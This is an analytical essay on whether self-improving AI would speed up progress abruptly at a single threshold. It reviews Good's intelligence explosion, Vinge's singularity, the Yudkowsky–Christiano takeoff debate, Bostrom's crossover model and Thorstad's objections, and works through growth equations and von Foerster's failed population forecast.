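# Is there a single threshold at which self-improving AI abruptly changes the pace of progress?

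## What is being asked, and what would count as a threshold?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more with the next round. AI companies already use their own models to write code and run experiments, so some form of this is under way. People disagree about how strong it can become and whether it would change the pace of progress gradually or at one identifiable point. The belief in a single point predates the technology and goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs.

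### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and presumably one better than itself. Its successor would be a better designer still, and so on. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

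Good had held this view for some years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that an explosion would "clearly occur" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the fullest account. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They educate it, teach it how it is built, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. A note defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. Good acknowledged there that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it more likely than not that no ceiling exists.

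Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow needs testing. A machine that is better at design than the people who designed it can probably produce at least one better machine. But an explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next, and that the generations not take longer and longer to build. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on forever. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, yet none is even 22% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the objection in economic terms, arguing that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some input outside the self-improvement loop holds it back.

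### From an explosion to a singularity, and to a name with three meanings

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge built on Good's idea of a runaway. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, through AI, computer networks, brain–computer interfaces or biology. Vinge called this event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This is mainly a claim about the limits of prediction. Vinge also expected rapid change, and the image of hours each longer than all the time before reflects that expectation, but a slow arrival of superhuman minds could make the future just as unpredictable.

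Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, separated these ideas into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One school extrapolates smooth curves of accelerating change. Vinge's school holds that nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours would do. Good's school, to which Yudkowsky belonged, expects a feedback cycle with a "classic tipping point". The strong forms of these views conflict. For example, anyone who extends a smooth curve of computing power to 2099 contradicts both Vinge and Good.

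Yudkowsky also popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Yudkowsky expected that the process "should either flatline or blow up", as quoted on the Alignment Forum's page on *recursive self improvement*, because anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Others objected early on, including a participant in a discussion of Yudkowsky's 2008 writing on the blog Overcoming Bias, who pointed out that computers had been helping to design the next computers for decades.

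That disagreement has since hardened into three uses of one term. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted them in a short research note:

- **Any feedback from better models to further improvement.** METR's researchers find this use in Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong.
- **Feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.** Here they name Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert requires a closed loop in which each model brings bigger improvements than the last and no efficiency leaks away. Lambert doubts that AI development will meet those conditions.
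- **Full autonomy.** Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people.

Even one author may need two of these senses. Cunningham's (2026) survey, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Clark separates a "maximalist" version, in which an AI autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. So a statement that recursive self-improvement "has begun" can be trivially true or plainly false, depending on which sense the speaker has in mind. The weakest sense causes the least confusion because it leaves the strength of the effect to be measured. METR's researchers decided against using the phrase as a technical term. They ask instead about *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress that keeps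 speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips.

### Kinds of growth

Much of the argument depends on the shape of a curve. The table shows three quantities that each start at 100 and gain 10 in the first year.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 10 each year | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
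| Exponential | add 10% each year | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 |
| Faster than exponential | add 10%, then 20%, then 30%, then 40% | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 |

The *doubling time* is how long a quantity takes to double. Under exponential growth it stays constant; at 10% a year, for example, it is a little over seven years. When growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time shrinks.

The doubling time can shrink so fast that the quantity reaches infinity by a fixed date. Suppose a quantity doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into sixteen years, and the equation gives infinity at the end of the sixteenth year. Mathematicians call this a *finite-time singularity*. In the last row of the table, the growth rate climbs for ever, but the value in any given year is finite.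 Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is a much stronger condition than Good's "far faster than ever before".

Since no real quantity becomes infinite, the date shows only that the equation must fail before then. In a famous example from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to world population. With the constants given in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the formula is 179 billion divided by T^0.99, where T is the number of years remaining until 2026.87. It gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960, which is close to the actual figure, but nearly 27 billion for 2020, which is more than three times the actual figure. The formula reaches infinity in mid-November 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.

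The fit was not a coincidence, either. The physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), found that the same kind of curve describes population from 1700 to 2000 well, with the singularity moved to 2030. The extrapolation failed even though the curve had fit three centuries of data. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) helps to explain why. It derives the curve from positive feedback, in which a larger population is more productive per head, and reaches von Foerster's formula by assuming that the feedback term is small. Near the singularity the term is large, so the assumption fails where the formula predicts the fastest growth.

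### What goes into AI progress

*Compute* is the computation available for training models, running them and doing experiments. More chips mean more compute, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months.

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Anthropic explained the idea to investors in November 2026 with an example that Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model needs 100 units of compute and a better method produces the same model with 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. The company can save the other 75 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or roughly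 2.5-fold a year.

*Diminishing returns* have the opposite effect, because each improvement takes more research effort than the last. If a team needs one year for its first 10% gain, two for the next and four for the one after, its progress slows even though the team works just as hard. To keep gaining 10% a year, it would have to double its effort at each step, with more people, chips or help from AI.

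### Three changes that look alike

Suppose a measure of AI ability stands at 100 and grows 10% a year. If it jumped to 150 overnight and then kept growing at 10%, that would be a jump in level, which would put progress about four years ahead without changing its pace. If it instead rose smoothly through 100 and grew 20% a year from then on, that would be a change in growth rate, with no jump in level.

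A third possibility is that the source of growth changes while the rate stays the same. Growth continues at 10%, but it now comes from AI systems doing the research, where it used to depend on hiring more researchers and buying more chips. The growth curve wouldn't show this change, so detecting it would require holding the researchers and chips constant and seeing whether progress fades, holds steady or speeds up. People who speak of "takeoff" often mean all three changes together, but it's not obvious that they would happen at the same time.

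### Four candidates for the threshold

Good's candidate is a *capability threshold*, a level of intelligence at which self-improvement is supposed to speed up abruptly. Later writers have tried to specify that level. In Cunningham's survey, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put a "critical threshold" at AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company.

A second group of writers looks for a *feedback threshold*, the point where the loop from better AI to faster AI research outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress. Crossing it requires that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raise the speed of algorithmic improvement by more than 1%. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates feedback with the first nuclear reactor, without claiming that AI must behave the same way. A fission reaction dies down if k, the average number of neutrons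 that one neutron gives rise to through fission, is below 1, and grows by itself if k is above 1. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi took k to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until his team shut the reactor down. A small share of the neutrons from fission arrives late. If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to give the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Crossing a sharp threshold can therefore be undramatic, because the effect depends on how far past it the system goes and how long each cycle takes.

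The third candidate is full automation of AI research, the point Favaro and Clark have in mind. Ajeya Cotra, whose milestones Cunningham also collects, distinguishes *adequacy*, when machines can just barely keep a field going without people; *parity*, when removing the machines would hurt the field more than removing the people; and *supremacy*, when removing the people would raise output. Years could separate adequacy from supremacy, so full automation is less of a single point than it sounds.

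Finally, there is the *trend break*, a change in the measured rate of progress, whatever its cause. Some economists set the threshold by convention. William Nordhaus, for example, defines a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. Anthropic reports a more modest break in the length of software tasks that models can complete, which used to double every seven months and now doubles every four, raising annual growth from about 3.3-fold to eightfold. It isn't possible to tell from these figures alone whether AI's help with research, more chips or better ideas caused the change.

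### Crossing one without the others

Any of these thresholds can be crossed while others are not. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle" in which engineers build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of copies achieve only slightly more than one. In that scenario, AI has reached the ability of Good's machine, or come close to it, but the pace of progress hardly changes.

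Full automation need not change the pace either. Cunningham and colleagues call research *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company that replaced its staff with machines at that point would get the same research for the same money. Faster or cheaper machines would help, but the gain could still fade if each discovery made the next one harder. Conversely, AI research could cross the feedback threshold without full automation. If researchers still choose the experiments and AI does the rest, the feedback loop may be strong enough to sustain acceleration, at least until human judgement becomes the *bottleneck*, the step that limits the pace however fast the others become.

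The feedback can also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. AI may be very good at speeding up one part of model training, and for a while this speeds up the whole process. But if a piece of low-level code already runs at half the speed the hardware permits, it can be made at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are likely. On a chart, the start of one might look just like the start of a lasting acceleration.

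The trend break is the easiest of the four to see and the hardest to interpret. A company that suddenly buys many more chips can cause one without any contribution from AI. The loop might also be strengthening while growth in chips and staff slows, and the two could roughly cancel, so that the trend stays straight even though the drivers of progress have changed. Telling these cases apart requires data on research inputs as well as results, and Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for the share of research spending that goes on running AI models.

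## What does Vinge's sentence about ever-longer hours claim?

The prologue of Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) describes a hostile mind growing inside new machines while two lesser minds hide in the local network and plan against it. As days pass, "each hour was longer than all the time before" for the hostile mind, a description exact enough to calculate with.

Clute (2020), in an introduction to the novel, explains that the newborn comes from an archive billions of years old, where a human expedition wakes it. The archive is in the Transcend, the outermost of four zones in Vinge's galaxy, each with its own physics. Almost nothing can think near the galactic core. Earth lies one zone further out, in the Slow Zone, where only limited AI is possible, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. Superhuman AI becomes possible in the next zone, the Beyond, and minds in the Transcend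 can become almost godlike. Under the novel's rules, then, no mind could grow like this anywhere near Earth.

Those rules are weak evidence of what Vinge expected in reality. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* explains them as a solution to a writer's problem. If nobody can predict life after a singularity, a science fiction author has no future to write about. Vinge could write about the future again by setting stories in a region where intelligence is capped.

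The newborn also differs from Good's machine in being an old mind waking from a sleep of five billion years. Its makers had presumably done much of the hard design work already, so diminishing returns might slow it less.

### One doubling an hour

If the length of an hour means experienced time, the amount of thinking the mind does while an ordinary clock advances by one hour, then each hour must hold more thinking than all the earlier hours combined. If the first hour holds one unit, the second must hold more than 1, the third more than 2, the fourth more than 4 and the fifth more than 8. The running total therefore more than doubles every hour.

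A single hour can hold less than twice as much experienced time as the one before. If the first two hours hold 1 unit and 100 units, the third needs only slightly more than 101. But the fourth then needs more than 202, and in the long run experienced time per hour must at least double every hour. The table shows that minimum for a mind that starts at human speed.

| Clock time since the start | Experienced time in one hour |
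|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 10 hours | 1,024 hours, or about six weeks |
| 1 day | 16.8 million hours, or about 1,900 years |
| 2 days | 2.8 × 10^14 hours, or about 32 billion years |
| 1 week | about 4 × 10^50 hours |

After two days, the mind would experience more than twice the age of the universe in a single hour. This is still ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time of only one hour. After t hours the mind has sped up by a factor of 2^t, which is finite for every t, so the equation never breaks down.

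Every exponential has roughly the property Vinge describes, provided the period is as long as the doubling time. The stock of AI chips, for example, grows by as much every seven months as in all the time before. The newborn's first day contains 24 doublings, which would take 14 years at the chip industry's pace.

The curve has no threshold within it either, because any ten hours of it look the same as any other ten once the vertical scale is adjusted. If the newborn crossed a threshold, it did so before the curve begins, perhaps on waking, and Vinge's sentence describes the pace after that.

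Vinge's wording fits more than one growth curve, however. Hourly doubling is only the minimum, and growth faster than exponential would also satisfy the sentence. A much weaker reading, probably not the one Vinge intended, takes "all the time before" to mean hours on an ordinary clock. A mind running at a constant 200 times human speed would then meet the condition for 200 hours, which is more than a week, without speeding up.

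### A series that ends on a date

A runaway that reaches infinity on a particular day needs a different curve. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, as quoted by the blogger Laurel Papworth, opens with one. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once AI systems as able as people do that work, they double their own speed after two years, so the next two years of work take them only one calendar year. The doublings after that take six months, three months and so on, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

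For almost all of those four years, Yudkowsky's machines improve more slowly than Vinge's newborn. Their first doubling takes about 17,500 times as long as the newborn's. The sixteenth is the first to take less than an hour, and it starts when little more than an hour of the four years remains. After 24 doublings, 7.5 seconds remain. After 60, the time left is shorter than one tick of a modern processor's clock, so the machines could not carry out even one step of the next improvement.

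The end date follows from a short equation. Let A be the ability of the machines and k a constant. Exponential growth obeys dA/dt = kA, because a fixed percentage of a larger A is a larger amount. In Yudkowsky's series the percentage itself also rises in proportion to A, since faster researchers finish sooner. That brings in a second factor of A:

dA/dt = kA²

Dividing by A² shows that the reciprocal, 1/A, falls at the constant rate k. If A starts at A₀, then

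1/A = 1/A₀ − kt

The right-hand side falls in a straight line to zero at t = 1/(kA₀), where 1/A is zero and A is therefore infinite. The same equation gives a doubling time of 1/(2kA) from any level A, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, A becomes infinite after four years, as in Yudkowsky's series.

Ray Solomonoff, who developed an early mathematical theory of machine learning, had reached a closely related law eleven years before. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts from a community of computer scientists whose work halves the cost of computing every four years. Money then buys artificial computer scientists, which join the community. When it is twice its original size, the cost halves every two years. With c for the size of the community, 1 at the start, and R for the yearly spending, Solomonoff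 derives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

where A is now a constant, about 0.173, chosen to match the four-year halving. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much computing capacity as the whole human community has, and c becomes infinite after roughly four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. A hundredfold cut in spending thus delays the infinite date less than fivefold, because the squared term does most of the work near the end.

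Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, and thought the weakest part of the equations was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He still called a growth factor of at least 100 "very likely" within the eleven years, which would start around 2025 by his cost estimates.

Both calculations assume that no doubling takes more work than the one before. If each doubling in Yudkowsky's series instead needed 50% more work than the last, the doublings would take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and the end date would move from four years to eight. If each needed twice as much work, the extra speed and the extra difficulty would cancel. Every doubling would take two years, so growth would be exponential, with no end date. If each needed three times as much, progress would slow down even though the machines kept getting faster.

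Yudkowsky (1998) soon disowned the series as a forecast, writing in a mailing-list message that it illustrated positive feedback and that nothing justified continuing the doubling for ever. Yudkowsky expected progress to be faster than the series implied, with sharp jumps from nanotechnology, quantum computing and machines rewriting themselves. Eugene Leitl (1996) had disputed even the first step, replying to Yudkowsky that computer power was no longer doubling every two years, partly because the rate at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising.

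### A singular date that has passed

Heinz von Foerster's population formula is of the same kind. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes the growth rate as proportional to N^(1+k), where N is the population and the best fit for k is about 1. The growth rate is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the population. The reasoning behind the formula also resembles the argument about AI. As Hart explains in *News just in* (2026), people, unlike bacteria, can invent things that let them multiply faster.

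Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the population doubling times that the formula implied: about thirty years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the precise day of the singularity, 13 November 2026, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. The formula is wrong even with that margin, since the UN figures in Statistics Times' *World population* show the population growing by only 0.83% in 2026 and not passing nine billion until about 2037.

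The trend had broken long before, but the break is easy to misdate. Population growth peaked at 2.28% in 1963, three years after the formula appeared, yet the formula kept giving good figures for about thirty more years. A 1987 follow-up in *Science*, listed by Stuart Umpleby, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993.

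The two dates differ because one concerns the population's growth rate and the other its size. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which for 1963 is about 1.6%. Actual growth was well above that, so the population moved ahead of the curve. By about 1983 the formula required growth of more than 2.28% a year, which was above the historical peak, while actual growth was falling. The population lost its lead within roughly a decade. Anyone comparing only population size with the curve would have noticed the break about thirty years late. A chart of AI ability could mislead in the same way, in either direction, if nobody also tracked how fast the ability was growing.

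Von Foerster's formula failed because people chose to have fewer children, not because of famine. The birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, whereas the formula assumed that a larger and more capable population would keep turning its gains into more people. Human ingenuity kept the world mostly fed, as DeGeurin (2026) points out in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, and von Foerster had expected that. He probably would not have minded the failure. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that the paper was partly tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected society to bring its numbers under control.

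For AI, the corresponding assumption is that developers keep using better systems to do more AI research. But a company could, for example, use most of its chips to serve paying customers instead, which would weaken the feedback loop even if there were no technical limit.

### What could make an hour longer

The most literal way for experienced time to grow is faster thought, in which one mind takes more steps per hour. If its speed doubled every hour, then after a day the newborn would do about 1,900 years of thinking in each hour, and every thought could build on the one before.

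The same total could also come from more minds in parallel. If 16.8 million copies each think at human speed for an hour, they have 16.8 million hours of experience between them, but no copy has thought for longer than an hour. They could check millions of separate designs, but they would do much worse on a long proof in which each step depends on the last, unless they could pass partial results along very quickly.

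Solomonoff discussed this difference in an afterthought to the 1985 paper. Two scientists working more or less independently produce about twice as much as one, and good communication raises that considerably. The parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail, so Solomonoff expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times the science. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligent. They can do things that no individual can, but they do many other things worse than a single brain, such as holding a conversation in real time.

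On a third reading, each hour brings more progress than all earlier hours together. This reading is the one that matters for the pace of AI development. It is also the strongest claim, because faster thought and extra minds are only inputs to progress. How much progress they produce depends on the problem, even without limits on energy, hardware and experiments.

Even a huge increase in speed may achieve little on some problems, such as guessing a password. A program that tries every combination of lowercase letters needs 26 times as many guesses for each extra letter. If its speed doubles every hour, then after a day it is 16.8 million times faster, but it can crack a password only five letters longer in the same time as before. After a week it can manage about 35 extra letters. Its speed grows exponentially, while the length of password it can crack grows by about one letter every five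 hours. Someone who noticed a flaw in how the password was stored could do better without any extra speed.

Most research isn't blind guessing, and a mind with 1,900 years to think would surely find some better methods. But then we have to count those methods as well as the speed. Yudkowsky complained in 1998 that the halving series ignored "increases in intelligence rather than mere speed".

Large accelerations have also happened without faster brains. Vinge compared people with animals, which often adapt no faster than natural selection can test each change in the world. People can try out possibilities in their heads first. That advantage comes from a better way of searching, since even faster natural selection would still have to test each change on living animals. In a debate collected as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one participant similarly argued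 that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while the brain's processing speed had not changed.

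## Is there a level of intelligence at which self-improvement abruptly speeds up?

Human technology advances far faster than natural selection does, and the biological change that made this possible was fairly small. Those who expect a capability threshold think AI could go through a similar change. They combine this analogy with a claim about what happens when a system works on its own design. The full argument goes roughly like this:

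1. More intelligence makes a system better at designing AI.
2. Below a certain level of intelligence, a system that tries to improve itself finds a few improvements and then stalls.
3. Above that level, each improvement enables the system to find the next one, and this continues for a long time.
4. The range between stalling and continuing is narrow, so AI development will cross it quickly.

If all four claims are true, progress speeds up abruptly when AI reaches that level. If the range is wide rather than narrow, AI may still end up improving itself very quickly, but the speed-up will be gradual and nobody will be able to say at what level it began.

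### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the gap between people and chimpanzees, who share about 95% of our DNA, "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. He compared the mind to a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay reviewing the debate, quotes the passage.

Natural selection works through small changes and had only a few million years to turn an ape-like ancestor into a person, so it can't have redesigned the brain from scratch. Yet people build nuclear reactors, and chimpanzees build nothing comparable. So a modest addition to a design can bring large gains in many fields, including some, like nuclear physics, that played no part in the selection.

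Yudkowsky also argues that human intelligence did not require a hundred times the hardware, since the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking had been worth little, natural selection would have shrunk the brain and saved the energy. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better ways of thinking must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

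Yudkowsky admits that this evidence yields hardly any numbers. It is decent evidence that the returns on intelligence had not collapsed by the time evolution reached humans, but weak evidence for a threshold, because a smooth curve could have produced the same history. Yudkowsky himself describes intelligence as increasing linearly with evolutionary effort, or moderately faster than linearly.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered the analogy in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for technology, so their lack of technology is weak evidence of what a mind slightly below the human level could do if it were designed to develop technology. Selection can improve one trait smoothly while a trait it doesn't act on jumps. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so Christiano expects them to find any simple and powerful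 addition early, while the systems they add it to are still weak.

Yudkowsky answers that the human case shows what is possible, whatever natural selection happened to favour. A small change to an ape's brain did produce a mind that can build reactors, so AI developers might come across a similar change. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines Christiano's reply critically, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A participant in the discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thinks such changes obviously existed, and asks instead whether AI developers would fail to find the equivalent. That seems the right question, because a change that everyone overlooks for years could cause a much bigger jump when somebody finally makes it than one that developers adopt as soon as it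 helps a little.

Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may also come from culture. People start with the knowledge of earlier generations, and there are far more people than chimpanzees. A species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once, so if that step explains most of the human advantage, making an AI somewhat smarter than a person would not necessarily bring a comparable gain.

Yudkowsky argues both sides of this. Individual intelligence matters as well as the ability to share knowledge, since chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. People may also have barely crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge, because they can't copy skills as machines could. But gaining some ability to pass on knowledge might matter more than later improvements to it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a thousand individuals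 who pass on 1% of their knowledge outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, but even if the thousand passed on everything, they could not outdo a hundred million who pass on 1%. Yudkowsky concludes that our ancestors probably crossed some thresholds, but doubts that every big one has been crossed.

The cultural explanation makes the analogy between human evolution and AI training less convincing. According to the analogy, evolution slowly built the human brain, which then gained abilities much faster than evolution could add them, and AI training will produce a system that likewise gains abilities faster than training can add them. Pope rejects this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that humans gained abilities so quickly because culture fixed a flaw peculiar to evolution, its failure to pass on what each brain had learned. AI developers can already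 keep a trained model and build on it, so they have less to gain from a similar fix.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's account of the human leap. Children today absorb far more knowledge than young chimpanzees do, but that doesn't prove that an unusual capacity for culture started the leap. Chihuahuas also differ greatly from wolves, but that doesn't mean their ancestors were unusually loyal and harmless. The human leap is a poor guide to where an AI threshold would lie because its cause is so uncertain.

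### Stalling and breaking through

The claim that weak systems stall doesn't depend on evolution. For example, an optimising compiler, a program that translates code into efficient machine instructions, may produce a faster version of itself when run on its own code. But the faster version applies the same optimisations, so a second pass improves little or nothing.

A stall could turn into a breakthrough if each improvement led to slightly more further improvement. If each one leads, on average, to another half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement. If the next is 0.9 times as large, the total approaches ten times the first, and at 0.99 it approaches a hundred times. If the next is at least as large, the total grows without limit.

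This only partly supports Yudkowsky's expectation that self-improvement will either level off or grow explosively. A system at 0.9 gets five times as much out of an initial improvement as a system at 0.5, so the approach to the threshold would be noticeable. How much warning this gives depends on how long developers take to get from 0.9 to 1, which the calculation doesn't estimate.

Yudkowsky also tried to estimate where the threshold lies, and thinks it is far below Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection produced people without foresight or the ability to reason about designs, after trying perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky imagines many fast copies of an AI as able as von Neumann, all working on AI design. If they could not start an intelligence explosion, probably nothing of roughly human intelligence could. Yudkowsky's median guess lies between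 a better optimising compiler and those copies, but Yudkowsky says it rests mostly on ignorance.

This range is very wide, and it doesn't describe a single level of intelligence. A crude system that tries an enormous number of designs might get as far as a clever one that tries a few, so more hardware alone could take a system over the threshold. If so, the threshold depends on both intelligence and computation, and different systems could cross it at different levels of intelligence. Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that systems below human level are no use for redesigning AI, just as mice would do no better than chance at redesigning mice. In that case people would have to make nearly all the improvements until an AI could do real computer science.

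Christiano's main objection also applies here. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is mediocre at it. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, technology usually develops this way because most technologies combine many small innovations and still work fairly well without some of them. If a team can do something well in a year, it can therefore often do it slightly less well in 0.9 years. Guns, for example, improved gradually from the arquebus to the musket and the rifle.

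Aircraft and nuclear weapons advanced in sudden jumps. Few people were working on powered flight, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row, and there are few intermediate steps between a glider and an aeroplane. The jump in nuclear weapons came from physics, since a chain reaction that almost sustains itself is of little use as a bomb. The essay argues that a lack of effort can't cause a jump in AI, because too many developers want the profits from a slightly worse system, but that AI could still jump if intelligence resembles a chain reaction.

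Yudkowsky thinks there is such a threshold, so a system just below it could behave very differently from one just above it, even if their designs were nearly identical. The slightly worse system may well come first, but perhaps only by days. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be extraordinarily fast, at about 19% growth a year. He also gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

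AI systems already help with AI research, so self-improvement can't first become possible at some future level of intelligence. A threshold would have to be the point where this help goes from weak to self-sustaining, and whether that happens depends more on feedback than on intelligence.

### Crossover

Bostrom put one such change at the *crossover*, the point where a system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out Bostrom's model, which divides the effort going into design by the difficulty of making progress:

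rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18.

We can reproduce those figures almost exactly with the equation

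dI/dt = kI(1 + I)

Here I is the system's intelligence, which also measures its design effort, and 1 is the effort of its makers. The total effort is therefore 1 + I, and the crossover is at I = 1. The equation has another factor of I because recalcitrance is assumed to fall as intelligence rises. The constant k is about 0.0385 per month, so that the makers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months.

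The pace of improvement increases smoothly through the crossover, which is only the point where the system's share of the work passes one half. When the system contributes a tenth as much as its makers, it improves at a pace that would double its intelligence every 16.4 months. The doubling time falls to 9 months at the crossover and to 1.6 months when the system contributes ten times as much as its makers.

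*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes a diagram by Bostrom in which the rate of progress changes sharply at the human level and again at the crossover. This would require the system's contribution to begin suddenly. The essay offers an alternative curve in which AI helps a little at first and then more and more. That curve reaches the human level sooner than Bostrom's because the help starts earlier, so a gradual takeoff may well be quicker.

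Thorstad objects to the assumption that recalcitrance falls. Bostrom supported it with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, by supposing that research effort had stayed roughly constant. But Thorstad cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace by spending far more on research. If recalcitrance is constant, the intelligence of a system that does all its own design work grows exponentially, without becoming infinite at any finite date. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear.

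AI can also improve through better algorithms, not just better chips, and Yudkowsky expected algorithms to provide most of the gains. So Thorstad's evidence removes the support that Bostrom offered, but it doesn't settle how hard further algorithmic progress will be.

### Do better minds design proportionately better minds?

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to state the missing step by proposing that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the tenth generation is about 2.6 times as intelligent as the starting point, and the seventy-third is more than a thousand times as intelligent.

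This premise is strong, but it doesn't imply a threshold, because if the proportion is the same at every level, intelligence grows by the same percentage in each generation. Growth would speed up abruptly only if the proportion were much higher above some level of intelligence than below it, or if the time between generations suddenly fell. That time might fall if machines took over from slower human designers, but the speed-up would then come from the change in who does the work, not from a special property of one level of intelligence.

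As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers argued that the difference between them was relatively small, but that Turing helped to design the computer while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer.

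Thorstad gives several general reasons to expect returns to fall:

- **Ideas become harder to find.** US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- **Bottlenecks remain.** Even if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous, the whole is only ten times faster.
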